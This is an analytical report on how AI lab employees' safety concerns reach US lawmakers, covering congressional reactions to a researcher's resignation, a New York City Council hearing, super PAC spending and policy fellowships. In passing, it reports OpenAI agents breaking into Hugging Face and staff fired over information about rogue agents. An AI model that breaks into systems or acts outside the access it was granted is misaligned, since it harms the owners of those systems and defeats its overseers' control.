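Even these tests wouldn't separate the motives completely, because people can sincerely want a law that also makes them richer. A bad motive also wouldn't make the law bad, since a 60-day wait could prevent a catastrophe even if its sponsor owned shares.

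### Leaders and staff

Leaders and at least some of their employees agree about pacing, as their signatures on the July letter show. They disagree most clearly about stopping. Amodei rejects a pause, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Some anonymous employees want their companies to stop training new models now. They and Amodei may agree that companies should stop if AI can't be built safely, but disagree about whether that is already the case.

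Some staff also supported SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. *A Right to Warn* called on companies to stop retaliating against employees who speak out, while companies were lobbying against laws with similar protections.

But executives sometimes ask for more caution than their staff do. Staff who signed the July letter asked only for the option of slowing down, and one signer from OpenAI wanted nothing "expansive" from governments. Amodei wants an actual slowdown, and he wants officials to have the power to block a training run. If Marks is right that senior people at Anthropic worry more than others there, many of its engineers may think their chief executive is asking for too much.

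Nobody has asked a representative group of lab employees about a 60-day wait, a government veto, a ceiling on intelligence or a ban on state laws. Engineers could have signed in July whether they thought Anthropic's 14 days were far too short or that any wait was a waste of time.

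## How individuals' views reach lawmakers

Lawmakers have no representative survey of lab employees either. They hear from people who warn the public, testify or donate to campaigns, and from organisations that advise legislators. Coxon's resignation is the best recent example of a public warning because many members of Congress reacted to it within days.

### What Congress did after Coxon resigned

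Coxon announced his resignation on a Tuesday. By Friday, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a select committee that would deal only with AI. But one senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

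The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) gives Coxon too much credit in claiming that his resignation did what a decade of hearings had not, by getting the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar behind the same bill. Less than two days after his post, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. Senators rarely get that far in two days, so they had probably begun work on the bill before he posted.

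The senators were discussing fairly strong rules. Developers would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Reuters, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The government could block unsafe models, though companies could challenge this in court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks. But President Trump suggested he wouldn't sign such a bill, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

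Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their bill the week before Coxon resigned, according to Common Dreams. It would ban superintelligence and halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator sets safety rules. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. The firm published the poll the day after Coxon's post, so it almost certainly interviewed most respondents before they had heard of him.

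| Action | When it began | Coxon's likely part |
|---|---|---|
| A House bill on frontier AI safety (Jay Obernolte) | June 2026 | None |
| Bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI (Sanders and Casar) | The week before he resigned | More publicity |
| Bill requiring a "kill switch" in AI systems (Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran) | Before he resigned | A new argument for passing it |
| Senate talks (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Almost certainly before he resigned | Some urgency, but the talks stalled |
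| Calls for action from dozens of members | The days after he resigned | The main cause |
| Gallego's select committee | The same week | Probably the occasion for proposing it |

Coxon seems to have contributed more publicity than information. The day after his post, Cruz called it "highly concerning" on television. But International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that Cruz also recalled Elon Musk, who heads an AI lab, telling him a year earlier that AI had a 10 to 20 percent chance of destroying humanity. Cruz had still tried to prevent states from regulating AI after hearing this.

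Two OpenAI insiders had also warned Congress under oath in September 2024, when Helen Toner, a former board member, and William Saunders testified to a Senate subcommittee. Toner said many people inside the top companies believed that success could at worst "lead to literal human extinction", according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. Saunders said that for long periods OpenAI employees could have bypassed its security and stolen its best models, including GPT-4. No federal safety law followed. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, acknowledged in November 2026 that "there's a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

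Coxon's warning came at a better time, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and members of Congress faced an election in eight weeks. It is impossible to say how much attention he would have got without the break-in, or how much his warning added to Congress's concern about it.

The election has probably improved the chances of a law. Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). More than two dozen House members have joined a new cross-party caucus on AI safety. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones, the development that worried the signers of the July letter. The select committee is less certain, because some incoming committee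 leaders don't want to give up their authority over AI.

National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) points out that most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate and that Trump can veto whatever passes. A safety bill backed by every Democrat would need four Republican senators to reach a final vote. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans.

### The New York hearing

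Coxon told a New York City Council hearing on AI on 5 October that, on the current path, humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI, which could end in extinction. Hubinger put the chance of extinction at more than 10 percent. That is probably much lower than Coxon's estimate, but Coxon's was for loss of control, which people could survive.

Kokotajlo and Turner testified remotely. Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and a slowdown. Turner addressed the argument for racing China. He told the council that China was "not our only potential adversary", because American companies might be building one that would be an enemy to everyone, including China. If he is right, the United States would not benefit from being first to build a system that nobody can control.

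Four companies also sent witnesses, who testified under oath. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns* (2026), only Meta agreed to come without the threat of a subpoena. Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody even after the council subpoenaed it.

The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the witnesses to estimate the risk of catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). The answer was better than that, because if OpenAI would refuse to train a model at any of those risks, it doesn't need to know which one is right. But it needs a way to show that the risk is well below 1 percent, and Dwyer didn't offer one. She said only that OpenAI should limit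 itself to training models for which it can make an extremely strong case that people will stay in control.

The council is considering bills that would require companies to disclose information about their AI tools, require third-party approval for AI systems used in the city, and give whistleblowers part of any fine a company pays for breaking the law. The payments could matter to an employee with valuable shares, but they would not have helped Coxon, because he didn't accuse Anthropic of breaking any law. Another bill would create a "kill switch" run by the city, according to Dugan in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. It is unclear how a city could switch off a model that runs in another state.

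Dugan also reports that a council member or colleague asked Dwyer about researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said she had not been involved, and that OpenAI's policies protect staff who report safety concerns. Even if the dismissals were justified, they would make current employees more hesitant to testify.

The witnesses at the hearing were a poor sample of lab staff. Coxon, Kokotajlo and Turner had all left because of worries about their employers. The four company witnesses had been sent to speak for their employers. Three worked on policy, and the fourth, Logan Graham, leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. The council heard from nobody who both currently trains models and was free to disagree with management.

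### Money on both sides

People in AI have also spent heavily on elections, mostly through super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on a race as long as they don't coordinate with the candidate. Two networks spent the most on AI policy in 2026. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
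|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light national rules | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investor Marc Andreessen | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Winners among the candidates it backed for Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

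In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit. The gift would equal just under a third of the network's reported spending.

Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act as a state legislator, ran for Congress in Manhattan and lost the Democratic primary in June. On these figures, Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him as Leading the Future spent to defeat him. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes him as having been "buried by Big Tech's coffers", but the race is a bad example of industry money overwhelming a candidate who had none, even though he might have lost by more without Public First's help.

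A lab employee could personally give Bores's primary campaign at most $3,500. About 4,300 people giving that much would have matched Public First's $15 million. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle, mainly to Republican campaigns, according to Miller and colleagues. If all 10,473 people LinkedIn lists at OpenAI had each given $3,500 to one candidate, the total would have been about $37 million.

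Personal donations would be better evidence of staff opinion than the super PACs' totals. Campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200, so a researcher could count how many people at each lab gave to Bores. The count would leave out most foreign employees, because only citizens and permanent residents may donate. It also wouldn't show why people donated, since a Google employee in New York might have supported Bores for his views on housing.

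The super PACs' money represents the views of few people other than the donors. Staff didn't vote on the donations from OpenAI's Brockman or from Anthropic. The donations are also an imperfect guide to the donors' own views. In November Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, after funding a group that helped defeat a candidate who had written a safety law. These positions could be consistent if he wants a limit that all labs share but dislikes state laws. His views may also have changed, since the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that he backed out of giving the network another $25 million in September.

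### What the midterm results show

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of their races and Public First's won 59 percent. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't mean it spent its money better. A group that gave only to candidates with a 95 percent chance of winning would see about 95 percent of them win, even if its money had no effect.

Leading the Future did badly in the riskier races it entered. It and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican who lost her Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The group also backed Republicans who lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina. Brad Carson, who co-founded Public First, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

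Party probably explains these defeats better than the candidates' views on AI do. Democrats won almost everywhere that year, and Republicans on both sides of the AI question lost, including several whom Public First had supported, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*.

In an exit poll, 56 percent of respondents said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also stresses anger about data centres. But somebody who votes against a data centre may mainly want cheaper electricity and have no opinion about superintelligence. The result gives Democrats a good reason to act on AI,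 but they can't tell from it whether to require a 60-day wait before labs use new models for research.

Money can also influence legislators without changing who wins an election. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, thinks Leading the Future wanted to scare legislators away from AI safety. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop a bill, and this wouldn't show up in election results. The threat is probably weaker now that so many of the candidates the network spent heavily on have lost.

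Public First's most lasting success may be the election of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who both have experience writing major state AI laws, Wiener in California and Rutinel in Colorado. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the bill that lab employees supported in 2024. It isn't clear that either man needed Public First's money to win.

### Research groups, fellowships and campaigns

Most members of Congress know little about AI and have few staff who understand it. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong still liked the idea of a select committee, because it could "do that work for me". Outside organisations can also do some of that work, and funders linked to effective altruism have paid for many of them.

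Toner's career shows how funding can help a person's views reach lawmakers. She worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), then helped to build Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which launched in 2019 with Open Philanthropy's money. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021. By the time she testified to the Senate, she had spent years studying AI policy with money from a funder that feared AI could cause human extinction. Without that money, a university might have had nobody in her job, though the source of her funding doesn't make her testimony wrong.

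The same funder supports the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and places them as fellows in congressional offices and government agencies. The fellowship pays their salaries, so the office gets an expert for free. A fellow may brief a senator before a hearing, comment on a draft bill, or explain what a training run is.

Former lab staff have also founded or joined such organisations. Beth Barnes left OpenAI and founded METR, whose tests give lawmakers evidence besides the companies' own claims. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, founded an institute that promotes outside audits. Paul Christiano, who had led an alignment team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. That institute was part of the Commerce Department, which would have gained new powers under the Senate proposal of September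 2026.

Campaign groups turn warnings into specific requests. Eight days after Coxon resigned, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing the summer's incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts". ARI (2026) asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that would let states pass stricter ones. The last request was relevant to the Senate talks, where negotiators were considering blocking some state laws. Coxon had asked for agreements to slow down, but hadn't addressed states' powers.

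The signatories included several groups that work mainly on AI risk, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI and the Future of Life Institute. Others were Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which can support audits without fearing extinction. Their signatures made the letter more persuasive in Congress but weaker evidence of what worried lab employees want. There is some overlap with the election money, because Carson has led ARI and co-founded Public First.

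### The charge of undue influence

Politico reported in 2023 that fellows funded by Open Philanthropy were working in offices that were helping to write AI rules. Critics complained that a billionaire's foundation had found a way to bring its views into government. They thought this would shift attention from present harms, such as discrimination and surveillance, to the risk of extinction. Some also suspected that strict licensing would help Anthropic, whose leaders have close ties to the same funders.

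Defenders of the fellowships reply that congressional offices choose their own fellows and can ignore their advice. They add that companies already spend far more on lobbying, so without independent experts Congress would learn about AI mostly from the firms it wants to regulate. This is a good defence of having fellowships, but it doesn't address how funders select the people they train. A funder that mostly trains people who already agree with it doesn't need to give them instructions. Offices could reduce the problem by disclosing who pays each fellow and taking experts from funders with different views.

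The suspicion about Anthropic is weaker, at least for the groups behind the September letter. Binding standards and compulsory audits would limit Anthropic's freedom, and ARI and the other signers said companies "cannot be trusted" to set the rules. But charities that hope to receive Anthropic shares as gifts still have a conflict of interest.

Those gifts could be very large. If, to use invented numbers, 500 employees each gave away shares worth $2 million, the total would be $1 billion, more than eight times what Leading the Future and Public First together reported spending on the midterms. American charities may not support candidates and can do only limited lobbying, so donations to them would mostly pay for research, training and fellowships. An employee who wanted to pay for election advertisements would have to sell shares, pay the tax and give the money to a political group.

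More employee donors would make this funding less dependent on a few billionaires, but it would still overrepresent the views of people who joined Anthropic early, when the shares were cheap and many of its small staff were worried about extinction. An engineer who joined OpenAI last year and thinks the danger is exaggerated has less to give away and little reason to spend it on AI policy.
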